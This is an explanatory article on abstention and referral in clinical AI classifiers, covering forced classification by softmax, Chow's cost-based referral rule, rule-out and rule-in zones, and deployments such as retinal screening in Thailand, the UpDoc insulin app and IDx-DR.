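# Abstention, referral to clinicians and the use of opaque models in clinical AI

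## Why a system that must always choose a class is unsafe

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories. In medicine, a case is usually an image, a set of test results or an extract from a patient's record, and the categories are diagnoses, grades of severity or simply "disease" and "no disease". Developers build most current classifiers by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match, as closely as possible, the labels clinicians have already given to a set of cases. The developers choose the categories before training begins, and the trained model must put every patient into one of them because it has no other output.

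A system that must always choose a class uses forced classification. The alternative is abstention, in which the system withholds a classification and marks the case as unclassified. If a clinician then takes over the case, the abstention becomes a referral, which the technical literature calls deferral. The abstention layer is the set of checks that determine whether to release a model's output.

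Classifiers also differ in how well people can understand them. A short scoring rule that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking is an interpretable model, because a person can work through the whole calculation by hand. A deep neural network passes an image through millions of multiplications. It is an opaque model, because nobody can follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can see every number. Most modern classifiers of medical images are opaque.

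### How an unlisted disease receives a label

A neural network classifier finishes its calculation with one raw score for each class on its list. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax then turns them into probabilities. For k classes with scores z₁ to zₖ, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

where exp(z) is the constant 2.718 raised to the power z. Every result lies between 0 and 1, and the results always sum to 1. The system then reports the class with the largest probability.

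Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, tested a classifier of this kind on photographs from Korean emergency departments. It can choose only urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) or cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it would give contact dermatitis, which is not on the list, one of these three labels. For illustration, suppose a photograph of contact dermatitis scores 2 for urticaria, 0 for herpes zoster and −1 for cellulitis. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which total 8.76. Dividing each by the total gives 84%, 11% and 4% after rounding, so the system outputs "urticaria, 84%".

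The formula contains no term for contact dermatitis, so it cannot assign that disease any probability. The 84% is the model's estimate of how likely urticaria is if the patient has one of the three listed diseases. A clinician who reads it as the chance that the patient has urticaria is misreading it. The softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −10 and −11 produce exactly the same 84%, 11% and 4%, so a picture that matches one class rather well and a picture that matches all three very badly can get identical probabilities.

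Diseases outside a classifier's list are common enough to matter. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used remote-dermatology records in which 26 common skin conditions accounted for about 80% of cases and hundreds of rarer ones made up the other 20%. Developers cannot simply lengthen the list, because many conditions have too few cases to train on. The team at Google required at least 100 cases to treat a condition as trainable, and 199 conditions in its data fell short, some with a single case. Clinics will also see conditions for which nobody collected any cases.

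*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, in which 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 magnified skin images covering eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included other conditions, mostly scars and benign inflammatory conditions. On average, the 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of the images of these other conditions as malignant (32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma). Basal cell carcinoma was probably the most common of these errors because it is often pink, as are scars and inflamed skin. If doctors had acted on these labels, nearly half of the patients with these other conditions might have had an unnecessary biopsy.

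The teams knew that the contest would include diseases outside the eight listed classes, and it offered a ninth answer for them. Some teams trained an extra model on healthy skin, warts and cysts; others let an image belong to none of the eight classes, or measured how evenly the probabilities were spread. Even so, the best 25 algorithms recognised only 11% of the unlisted images as such, about what guessing among nine answers would achieve, and the top-ranked algorithm recognised 1.6%. Dermatologists also found the task hard and got 26% correct. The exact rates apply to the 2019 algorithms and that set of images, but they show that adding a "none of these" option is far from enough to make a model recognise unlisted diseases.

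Evaluations can also hide the problem by leaving such images out. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* presents an eight-class model and tests it on the same contest images after removing the unknown category, which leaves 6,191 of the 8,238. This is a fair test of how well the model separates the eight diseases, but it doesn't show how the model would perform in a clinic where a quarter of the patients have something else.

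### Four reasons to abstain

A disease missing from the model's list of classes is one reason to withhold a label. There are three other reasons, and a designer needs to distinguish them because they appear differently in the model's output and require different action afterwards.

The case may fit more than one of the listed classes. An early shingles rash can look like cellulitis, even to a model trained on both diseases, and scores of 1, 0.9 and −2 would give probabilities of 51%, 46% and 3%. A further test or a day's wait may show which disease it is.

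A case may be unlike the training data even though its diagnosis is one of the classes the model can choose. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a model that locates organs on scans and is given a scan of a patient whose organs are mirrored. Equipment can have the same effect. One research system for eye disease worked on scans from one machine but failed on scans from another until its developers added a step to standardise the images. A difference that affects a whole hospital or period, rather than one unusual patient, is usually called distribution shift.

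The data may be missing or poor, for example because a photograph is out of focus or a blood test never came back. Many systems replace a missing value with the average from the training patients. Since the average patient is usually not very ill, this can push the output towards "low risk". The remedy may be as simple as taking a new photograph.

The correct answer may also be missing from the system's list of classes. This problem overlaps with unfamiliarity but is harder to catch, because the image can look ordinary. Guha Roy and colleagues find it comparatively easy to detect images that are of poor quality or show no skin disease. They find it harder to detect an unseen skin disease photographed with the same cameras on the same sort of patients, because the differences are subtle.

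A low top probability is a good sign of ambiguity, because two classes with similar scores must split the total between them. It is not necessarily a sign of the other three reasons to abstain. The softmax compares the listed classes only with each other, so anything that raises one score well above the rest produces high confidence, whether the cause is the disease, a quirk of the scanner or a resemblance to something not on the list. Confidence does sometimes fall on unfamiliar cases, and a widely used detection method relies on this, but Guha Roy and colleagues note from earlier work that deep networks often make overconfident predictions on these inputs. An abstention layer that checks only the top probability therefore handles ambiguity properly but catches the other three problems only when confidence happens to fall.

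### The unsafe failure mode

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) calls this behaviour an "unsafe failure mode", in which the system makes a prediction despite having no confidence in its accuracy or too little information to make one. Its example is a decision-support tool that predicts a low risk of disease while some of the relevant data are missing. A clinician who sees only "low risk" cannot tell that the prediction was based on incomplete data.

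Opacity makes this worse. With a points-based score, a doctor can see that the line for the missing blood test is empty and discount the total. An opaque model shows only the result, so the doctor cannot tell a sound prediction from a baseless one unless the system also indicates how far to trust it. Challen and colleagues conclude that a statement of confidence is essential for an opaque system, and that the system should refuse to predict either way when confidence is low. They add that it may also need to refuse when information is insufficient or when it detects a case unlike its training data.

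This argument rests on safety practice, not on an experimental finding. It holds up well as a minimum requirement but not as a sufficient one, because some of the contest entries that failed to recognise unlisted diseases had used measures of confidence to detect them. Challen and colleagues recognise this problem. They describe a usually reliable system that is shown an unfamiliar lesion and confidently gives a low risk of malignancy. A busy clinician doesn't question the result and stops considering alternatives. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence.

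For some years, researchers paid little attention to these problems. Kompa and colleagues reported in January 2021 that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstention. The models covered diabetic eye disease, skin cancer, and pneumonia and tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Their papers also didn't report calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% should prove correct. The finding is best read as history because it covers only four well-known papers from 2016 and 2017, all describing research models. But when Lee's team showed its classifier's answers to emergency staff, each photograph still came with one of the three labels and no probability.

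### Four engineering routes to safety

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) takes four strategies that other branches of engineering have long used against dangerous failures and looks for the equivalent of each in machine learning. It defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of serious harm. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty arises when we lack the knowledge to determine those probabilities. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training cases, which reduces risk if future patients resemble past ones but does not reduce epistemic uncertainty. That uncertainty hardly matters when choosing how to compress a video stream, but it does matter in fields such as medical diagnosis, one of Varshney's examples.

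**Inherently safe design** removes the hazard, as when the builder of an airship leaves out the hydrogen. Varshney puts interpretability in this category because people who can read a model can find a rule that reflects a quirk of the training data and delete it before it does harm. He would also exclude variables that have no causal link to the outcome. He accepts that measured accuracy may fall, though whether it must is a long-running dispute. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give an example from outside medicine. A model at IBM predicted which employees would resign, and because its rules were readable, the developers noticed that some of them relied on contract clauses from a past company takeover, a pattern that was about to lapse. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after an opaque model has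 given its output, as inherently safe design, because such an explanation is not the rule that made the prediction.

**Safety reserves** are margins that engineers build into a design, such as making a beam strong enough to carry several times its expected load. The equivalent here is a model built for the worst plausible conditions as well as the average ones. Let θ be something the developers do not know, such as how common the disease will be at the next hospital. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss from errors for a model h under that condition, and R*(θ) the lowest expected loss achievable if θ were known in advance. The developers then choose the model that minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) / R*(θ) over the plausible values of θ.

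**Safe fail** means designing a system so that its inevitable failures are harmless, as an electrical fuse does. In clinical terms, a system is fail-safe if its failure leaves the patient no worse protected than ordinary care would. Varshney's version for machine learning is the reject option, an older name for abstention followed by referral. The model gives no prediction when it cannot give a reliable one, and a person examines the case instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh add the condition that there must be time for someone to look. A skin clinic usually has that time, but a machine that acts within milliseconds can only stop.

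Procedural safeguards are measures taken outside the system. The traditional ones are audits, staff training and posted warnings. Varshney adds interfaces that help non-specialists avoid mistakes when setting up a model, and open code and data that outsiders can examine.

A system that must always choose a class has no safe-fail option, because it cannot abstain. If its model is also opaque, it loses most of the inherently safe option too, since nobody can read the model and remove the bad rules. Only its margins and surrounding procedures remain, and these are weak protection for a diagnosis. This is the engineering case for pairing an opaque model with abstention, and the clinical argument leads to much the same conclusion.

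A classifier with a reject option usually rejects patients who fall close to the boundary it draws between two classes in the space of possible patients. This makes sense where there are plenty of training cases, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap. Varshney warns that where training data are sparse, the boundary's position depends on the assumptions built into the model's form, so distance from it means very little, a problem that many designs overlook.

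Suppose a model predicts disease from one blood measurement x, using the score 2 × (x − 5), and all the training patients had values between 3 and 7. The model gives a probability of 50% at x = 5 and 98% at x = 7. For a new patient with a value of 15, it gives more than 99.9999%. That value might be a laboratory error or a sign of some other disease, and the near-certainty comes entirely from extrapolating the score far beyond the training data. A rule that refers cases close to 50% would never refer this patient. Varshney recommends that a rare combination of features should always go to manual examination, however far the case is from the decision boundary.

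### Coverage, selective risk and what the clinician sees

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that can abstain, because any such system can look accurate by classifying only the easy cases. Coverage and selective risk replace that figure. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system classifies, and the referral rate is the share that it doesn't. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it classifies. Labelling a disease that is not among the system's classes counts as an error.

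Lee's team calculated these measures for 100 photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The classifier made 4 errors when it labelled every image. If it withheld labels with a top probability below 0.80, it would refer 6 images and mislabel 2 of the other 94, giving a coverage of 94% and a selective risk of 2.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would reduce coverage to 88% and leave one error, a selective risk of 1.1%. No threshold in the analysis would have prevented that last error, in which the model labelled a case of shingles as urticaria with a recorded probability of 1.00, even though shingles was on its list of diseases.

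These are small numbers, and Lee and colleagues tried out the thresholds on the same images they used to report the results. The more serious limit is that all 100 patients had one of the three listed diseases, because the researchers collected the photographs by confirmed diagnosis. The system correctly classified 83 of the 84 images with a recorded probability of 1.00, which looks like excellent calibration, but nobody knows what the figure would be for patients with contact dermatitis or drug eruptions. Coverage and selective risk depend on the patients tested as well as the system, so they can be only as realistic as that set of patients.

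How much harm an error does also depends on the clinician's role. "Human-in-the-loop" is the common term for any arrangement in which a clinician decides or checks some or all cases. The clinician may check every output, treating the system's label as advice, or may receive only the referred cases, so that the system's label stands for all the rest. Kompa and colleagues propose something close to the first arrangement when they suggest that an abstaining model could still display its output, with the abstention flagging it for a closer look.

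All nine members of staff in the Korean study saw the shingles photograph with the wrong label beside it, and all nine classified it correctly. If they had received only the images below the threshold, none of them would have seen it, and the patient would have gone home with a diagnosis of hives. This is weak evidence that people catch a machine's mistakes in general, because it is one easy image that all nine had also classified correctly without help. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts the common assumption that a clinician will step in when the system errs, partly because doctors who train alongside such systems may never acquire the skill to overrule them. But a clinician who checks every output at least has the chance to catch an error, whereas if only referred cases reach a person, the abstention layer is the last check on every case it lets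 through.

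## Choosing when to refer and what happens next

A system that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. For example, a system that looks for a single disease might estimate each patient's probability of having it and use two thresholds. It clears patients below the lower threshold, reports disease above the upper one and refers cases in between to a clinician. The right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is a clinical judgement that can't be derived from the model.

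### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out where to set the thresholds for referral. His rule is to refer a case when the expected loss from the best available classification exceeds the loss from referral. The expected loss from a classification is the harm it does if it is wrong, multiplied by the probability that it is wrong.

Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 50, a false alarm 1, a referral 0.5 and a correct classification 0. If a patient has the disease with probability p, clearing the patient has an expected loss of 50p, because clearing does harm only if the disease is present. Diagnosing the disease has an expected loss of 1 − p, and referral has a loss of 0.5 whatever p is.

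| Probability of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of calling disease | Cost of referral | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Clear |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 40% | 20.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 70% | 35.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Call disease |

Referral has a lower expected loss than clearing the patient when 50p is more than 0.5, or p is above 1%, and a lower expected loss than calling disease when 1 − p is more than 0.5, or p is below 50%. The system therefore clears patients below 1%, calls disease above 50% and refers everyone in between.

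Without referral, there would be a single threshold where 50p equals 1 − p, which is at 1/51, or about 2%. Because one missed disease is as bad as 50 false alarms, a patient just above this threshold would get a positive result even though it would be wrong 98 times in 100. Patients near the threshold gain most from referral. It reduces expected loss by 0.48 for someone at 2% and by only 0.10 for someone at 40%.

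The system should refer fewer patients as the loss assigned to a referral rises. If a miss has a loss of M, a false alarm F and a referral R, the system clears patients whose probability of disease is below R/M, calls disease above 1 − R/F, and refers those in between. Referral is useful only while R is less than MF/(M + F). With M = 50 and F = 1, a referral loss of 0.9 means the system would refer only patients with a probability between 1.8% and 10%. At about 0.98 the two thresholds meet at 2% and referral stops being useful for anyone, because the better of the two classifications never has a higher expected loss than that.

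*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the simpler case in which a miss and a false alarm each cost 1. If a referral then costs 0.2, the system classifies a patient only when one of the two classes has a probability above 80%. Many designs use this single confidence threshold, but it works badly when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. It would clear a patient with a 15% probability of disease, because the 85% probability of no disease is above the threshold. With the costs in the table, clearing this patient has an expected cost of 7.5, fifteen times the cost of a referral.

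Chow's rule gives the best possible thresholds only if the probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody has such probabilities in practice. The objection is fair, but it matters less than it seems to, because the rule needs only to place a patient on the correct side of a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, patients at 88% and 96% get the same answer. Calibration therefore matters most close to the thresholds. The lower threshold is hard to check, because among 500 patients with a true probability of 1%, only about five have the disease. Like any threshold on a probability, the rule handles ambiguity, but unfamiliar or poor inputs need separate checks.

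### The cost of a referral

The 0.5 in the example might cover a clinician's time and a patient's journey, but it leaves out the possibility that the clinician takes weeks to respond or gets the answer wrong.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured how often specialists err on the same task as a model. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. Among 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, the model detected 91.4% of vision-threatening disease, while the retina specialists who re-read the images as a safety check detected 84.8%. Both gave a correct negative result to about 95% of patients without vision-threatening disease.

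If the specialists in the worked example also miss 15.2% of disease and raise a false alarm for 4.5% of patients without it, a referral costs 0.5 + (50 × 0.152 × p) + 0.045 × (1 − p). The system should then clear patients below 1.3% and call disease above 5.3%, referring only those in between, whereas before it referred patients from 1% to 50%. Referring a patient with a 40% probability of disease would cost 3.57, mostly because the specialist might miss the disease, while calling disease straight away would cost 0.60.

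This calculation is only an illustration, and it probably understates the benefit of referral. A clinician who receives the patient can examine the eye instead of rereading the same photograph, and may look more carefully at a case on which the model abstained. A fuller calculation would also let the cost of referral vary with the clinician's skill on each case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) does in its version of Chow's rule. But a designer who leaves out clinicians' errors assumes that every referral ends in the correct diagnosis.

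Delay has a similar effect because it mostly harms patients who have the disease. If waiting causes each of them 2 units of harm, it adds 0.8 units to the expected harm of referring someone with a 40% probability of disease, but only 0.02 units for someone with a 1% probability. A slow clinic is therefore a reason to lower the threshold for diagnosing disease, or to find a way to see patients just below it sooner.

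### Rule-out, grey and rule-in zones

The two thresholds create three zones. The system clears patients in the rule-out zone and calls disease in the rule-in zone, while a clinician decides in the grey zone between them. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundaries from reliability targets instead of costs. A hospital chooses a minimum negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are free of the disease, and a minimum positive predictive value, the share of patients called diseased who have it. The software then tries every score in the hospital's past cases as a threshold and keeps the widest rule-out and rule-in zones that meet the targets.

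A hospital committee may find it easier to agree that 99% of cleared patients must be healthy than to decide how many false alarms equal one missed cancer. But the two methods can give different answers, because a predictive value is an average over everyone in the zone. Suppose 900 patients each have a 0.5% probability of disease and another 100 each have a 5% probability. Clearing all 1,000 gives a negative predictive value of just over 99%, which meets the target. Chow's rule, with the original 1% threshold, would refer the 100 higher-risk patients.

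Kim and colleagues also offer a version in which the hospital assigns a value to each possible outcome, including referral, and the software searches for the pair of thresholds with the highest total value. When they treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy cleared nobody and referred everyone except the most certain positive cases to a clinician, which a hospital should expect if it sets an infinite penalty for a miss.

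They then used the zones to compare two commercial products for reading mammograms, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of them with cancer. The usual overall measure of such a product is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. The first product had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. At the strictest safety level, which allowed no cancers among the cleared patients, the first product cleared 167 patients and the second cleared 290, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150). At safety levels below 95%, the first product did better and left fewer cases in the grey zone.

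The reversal is possible because the AUC gives equal weight to every pairing of a sick patient with a healthy one, while the strictest rule-out zone ends at the lowest score the model gave any cancer. A model that ranks nearly all the pairs correctly but gives a few cancers very low scores can have a high AUC and a small rule-out zone.

It also makes the result fragile, since one odd mammogram can move the boundary a long way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds near 100% rest on very few cases and that their confidence intervals may not capture all the instability. The 100% applies only to those 400 cancers. Even if future patients came from the same population, the next cancer would have a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below all of them. And 40% of the test patients had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, which changes the predictive values. A screening programme therefore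 can't use these results to determine how many women either product could safely clear, but they are a good reason not to choose between the products on AUC alone.

*TRUST* (2026), a paper on safely dismissing normal mammograms, reports a similar result. Of the five versions tested on one dataset, its proposed model dismissed the largest share of cases but had the lowest AUC. On another dataset, it dismissed the largest share and had the highest AUC. AUC is therefore a poor guide to how well a system clears patients, although a high AUC isn't a bad sign.

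Kim and colleagues also had the original radiologists' readings, which give some idea of what a referral would have achieved. The radiologists were least accurate in the strictest rule-out zone. That zone was defined to contain no cancers, so their many errors there were all false alarms. Referring these patients would have led to unnecessary recalls.

Both the radiologists and the models performed poorly in the grey zone. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), which also uses mammography data, finds that assuming the radiologist's scores are unrelated to the AI's leads to wrong predictions. A designer estimating the drawbacks of a referral should therefore use clinicians' error rate on grey-zone cases, which is likely to be higher than their average. The same paper finds that when the AI is much more accurate than the radiologist, a three-zone arrangement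 can perform substantially better than the radiologist alone but no better than the AI alone.

### After the abstention

An abstention protects a patient only if something useful happens next, and the right action depends on why the system abstained.

Repeating the test makes sense when the data are poor. In a study of retinal photography that MDedge reported, 42.5% of photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by trained photographers in specialty clinics. A second photograph by the same person with the same camera may well fail for the same reason, so the repeat should change something, such as who takes the picture or whether drops widen the pupil first. The number of attempts should also be limited.

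Asking for more data suits ambiguous cases and cases with missing values. This may take very little time or effort if the answer is already in the patient's record, for example in an earlier scan. If it requires another appointment, it causes the same delay as a referral and may still not settle the question.

When a clinician has to see a case, whether the referral should be immediate or routine depends on how much harm a delay could cause. A patient with a 40% probability of a serious disease should normally be seen before one with a 2% probability, even though the system refers both. A system that outputs only "refer" discards this information. When the input is unfamiliar, the probability is no guide to urgency, so staff have to go by the patient's symptoms and the worst condition that could plausibly explain them.

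The last option is the standard pathway, the care patients would have had without the system. This is the most direct way to make an abstention fail-safe, but it works only if the hospital can still provide that care. A hospital that has cut its reading staff because the system handles most cases may be unable to do so.

Showing nothing after an abstention is unsafe if staff read the blank result as "normal". In the worked example, sending home a patient with a 40% probability of disease has an expected loss of 20, against 0.5 for the intended referral. If staff do this with every abstention, they in effect raise the rule-out threshold from 1% to 50%. The danger is greatest with systems that only raise alerts, because no alert could mean that the model found nothing, that it abstained or that the image never reached it.

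Established eye-screening programmes avoid this by treating an unreadable image as a screening result. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes how they refer these patients for further care, along with those who have vision-threatening disease. An AI system can similarly display "not assessed" with the reason and the next step, and keep the case on a named person's list until a clinician closes it.

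### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Google's early use of retinal screening in Thailand shows what can happen when a system abstains cautiously but the next step is badly chosen. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses during eight months of visits to 11 clinics that used the system to look for diabetic retinopathy.

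Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and typically got results within one or two weeks of sending them. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and usually got an answer within days, occasionally within hours. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), a report in MIT Technology Review, says the old process could take up to ten weeks. The AI could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

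The developers had designed the model to reject any photograph below a set quality, which was a reasonable precaution because it was trained on high-quality scans. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some lost time trying to retake or edit rejected images.

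The journey was a serious burden for many patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that most people with diabetes in Thailand live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. The country had about 1,500 ophthalmologists and 4.5 million people with diabetes, and it aimed to screen 60% of those people, or 2.7 million, each year. If a fifth of those screened had needed an appointment because their photographs were unreadable, that would have added 540,000 appointments a year, or 360 for every ophthalmologist. Referrals that each seem a small burden can together overwhelm a service, and the resulting queue makes each one slower and more burdensome.

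In Chow's terms, the quality check was set as if referral were a small burden, when it was a large one. It also left some patients worse off, since a remote specialist might previously have been able to read the same photograph without the patient having to travel. During the study, the team changed the protocol to improve what happened after the model rejected an image, while the model's caution stayed the same. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, so they could check that a referral was necessary before the patient travelled.

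Another idea was to train nurses to judge borderline cases themselves. That would have needed care, because most of the nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but didn't know how to assess its severity.

These clinics were early users of the technology, but images were rejected elsewhere too. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in Thailand. There is little evidence on what happens afterwards to patients whose images are rejected. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, finds that AI screening increases the number of patients who attend follow-up appointments. However, the studies it covers lack data on ungradable images, so they don't show how many patients with such images dropped out.

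### An insulin app that can withhold advice

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and the company announced it on 25 June 2026, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). Patients can report their blood glucose, meals, doses and symptoms by talking or typing to a large language model. The dose instructions follow a plan that a clinician has set in advance, which specifies the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and how to adjust the dose.

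The app abstains by locking. According to the manufacturer's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, a symptom covered by the plan may change the dose or lock the system. A symptom that the plan does not cover always locks it, and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention. A forced classifier, by contrast, assigns an unlisted disease to one of the categories it was given.

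Other limits apply before a lock is necessary. No single adjustment can change the dose by more than 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If blood glucose is too low or too high, the app can tell the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or get help immediately. Giving the patient a specific instruction instead of a blank screen matters a great deal at home, where no clinician would notice that something is missing.

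The lock works from a list, so it needs no probability estimate or threshold, but it does depend on the patient mentioning the symptom and the software recording it correctly. If the conversational part of the app missed an unlisted symptom or mistook it for a listed one, the patient could receive a dose when the app should have locked.

The company did no clinical testing for the clearance. It relied on similarity to an earlier insulin calculator, d-Nav, and on tests of software, cybersecurity and usability. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* concludes from the usability studies that patients and clinicians can perform the critical tasks safely. Such studies cannot show how often the app will lock in everyday use or how many patients will then seek care. DHInsights cites a trial published in 2023 in which the underlying technology improved blood-glucose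 control and adherence compared with standard care. That trial predates the company, and the results DHInsights lists are about the treatment, not the effects of withholding advice.

The clearance also lets the company make certain planned changes without a new application, as long as they pass tests agreed in advance. For example, the company may change the definitions of the symptoms that UpDoc recognises. The conditions under which UpDoc withholds advice could therefore change after a clinic has approved the system, so the clinic should check those definitions again with each new version.

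## Adding an abstention layer to an opaque model

An abstention layer can work with a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, because the layer's checks use only the input, the model's intermediate values and its output probabilities. The system applies the checks in the order below and releases a label only if the case passes all of them.

| Step | What it uses | Typical reason for referral |
|---|---|---|
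| Input-quality check | The image or record | Blurred photograph, missing blood test |
| Test for unfamiliar input | Numbers inside the model, compared with those for training cases | Unlisted disease, new type of scanner |
| Opaque model | The input | None (it produces the probabilities) |
| Confidence check | The probabilities from one or several models | Two diagnoses fit about equally well |
| Release or referral | The results of all the checks | Failure of any check |

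The order matters because a blurred photograph may also look unfamiliar to the model and lower its confidence. Staff are more likely to learn that they need another photograph if the quality check comes first. The steps can overlap in software, since a test for unfamiliar input often has to run the first part of the model to get the numbers it compares.

An abstention layer needs access to the model, but not an explanation of how it works. A hospital that buys a product that returns only a label can check the images it sends in, but it can't measure anything inside the model or set its own confidence threshold. A buyer who wants to add these checks has to ask for the probabilities, and preferably the model's internal values, before signing the contract.

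### Input quality and IDx-DR

IDx-DR checks photographs from primary care clinics for diabetic retinopathy. The FDA authorised it in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, meaning that no clinician has to interpret the image or the result. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* gives its current name as LumineticsCore.

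*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with one algorithm for image quality and another for diagnosis. The quality algorithm uses separate detectors to check that four photographs, two of each eye, show the right area of the retina and have adequate focus, colour balance and exposure. Within seconds, the operator can see whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. The system returns "insufficient quality" as its final answer only if these attempts also fail.

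The manufacturer funded the trial, which took place in ten primary care practices. The operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. An independent reading centre graded the disease in 852 of the patients, using better photographs and retinal scans. IDx-DR could not grade 33 of the 852, or 4%. Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops before the system could give a result, so the 4% depends heavily on those second attempts.

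Ten of the 33 ungraded patients (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of the patients the system graded. The system detected 173 of the 198 cases among the patients it graded (87%). The clinic's handling of the ungraded patients doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it changes how many people with disease reach a specialist. If the clinic refers all the ungraded patients, 183 of the 208 people with disease reach a specialist (88%). If it sends them home, only 173 do (83%).

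Results were very different at a German diabetes hospital where staff used no pupil-widening drops and could not retake photographs after submitting them. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* that the system could not grade 228 of 875 patients (26.1%), and that staff could not obtain a full set of images from another 92 (10.5%). Staff avoided the drops because they can be dangerous for some patients when no eye specialist is present. Unlike the trial's patients, these patients were already in hospital for their diabetes. The referral rate for poor images therefore depends on the procedure and the patients, so a clinic can't assume the trial's 4% will apply to it.

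Some patients were more likely than others to go ungraded. The patients the system could grade had a mean age of 46, compared with 61 for those whose images it rejected and 64 for those without a full set of images. It could grade only 32% of patients with a pupil narrower than 3 mm. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, staff failed to get a full set from 37%, so the patients most in need of a diagnosis were especially likely to leave without one. Training helped at least one medical student, whose share of ungradable patients fell from 46.9% on the first day to none on the fourth, but rose again to 18.8% after a break of 196 days.

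Sending the rejected photographs to a specialist would have helped only a few of these patients. Just 5.1% of the available images were ones that an ophthalmologist could grade but the software could not. For this hospital, drops or another photograph would probably have been a better next step than a remote reading.

IDx-DR can report diabetic eye disease, no diabetic eye disease or poor image quality, but it has no output for other diseases that a good photograph may show. In the American trial, 11 patients with gradable images had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 26 had deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The system reported no diabetic eye disease above its threshold in 6 of the 11 and 13 of the 26. These results may well have been correct about diabetic eye disease, but a patient could take them to mean that their eyes were healthy.

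### Recognising an unfamiliar case

Kompa and colleagues point out that many methods of estimating uncertainty rely on the distance between a new case and the cases the model has already seen. For an opaque model, this distance is usually measured using the internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an input before it calculates its final scores. The list might contain 40 numbers or several thousand, and the distance can be measured without knowing what any of them means.

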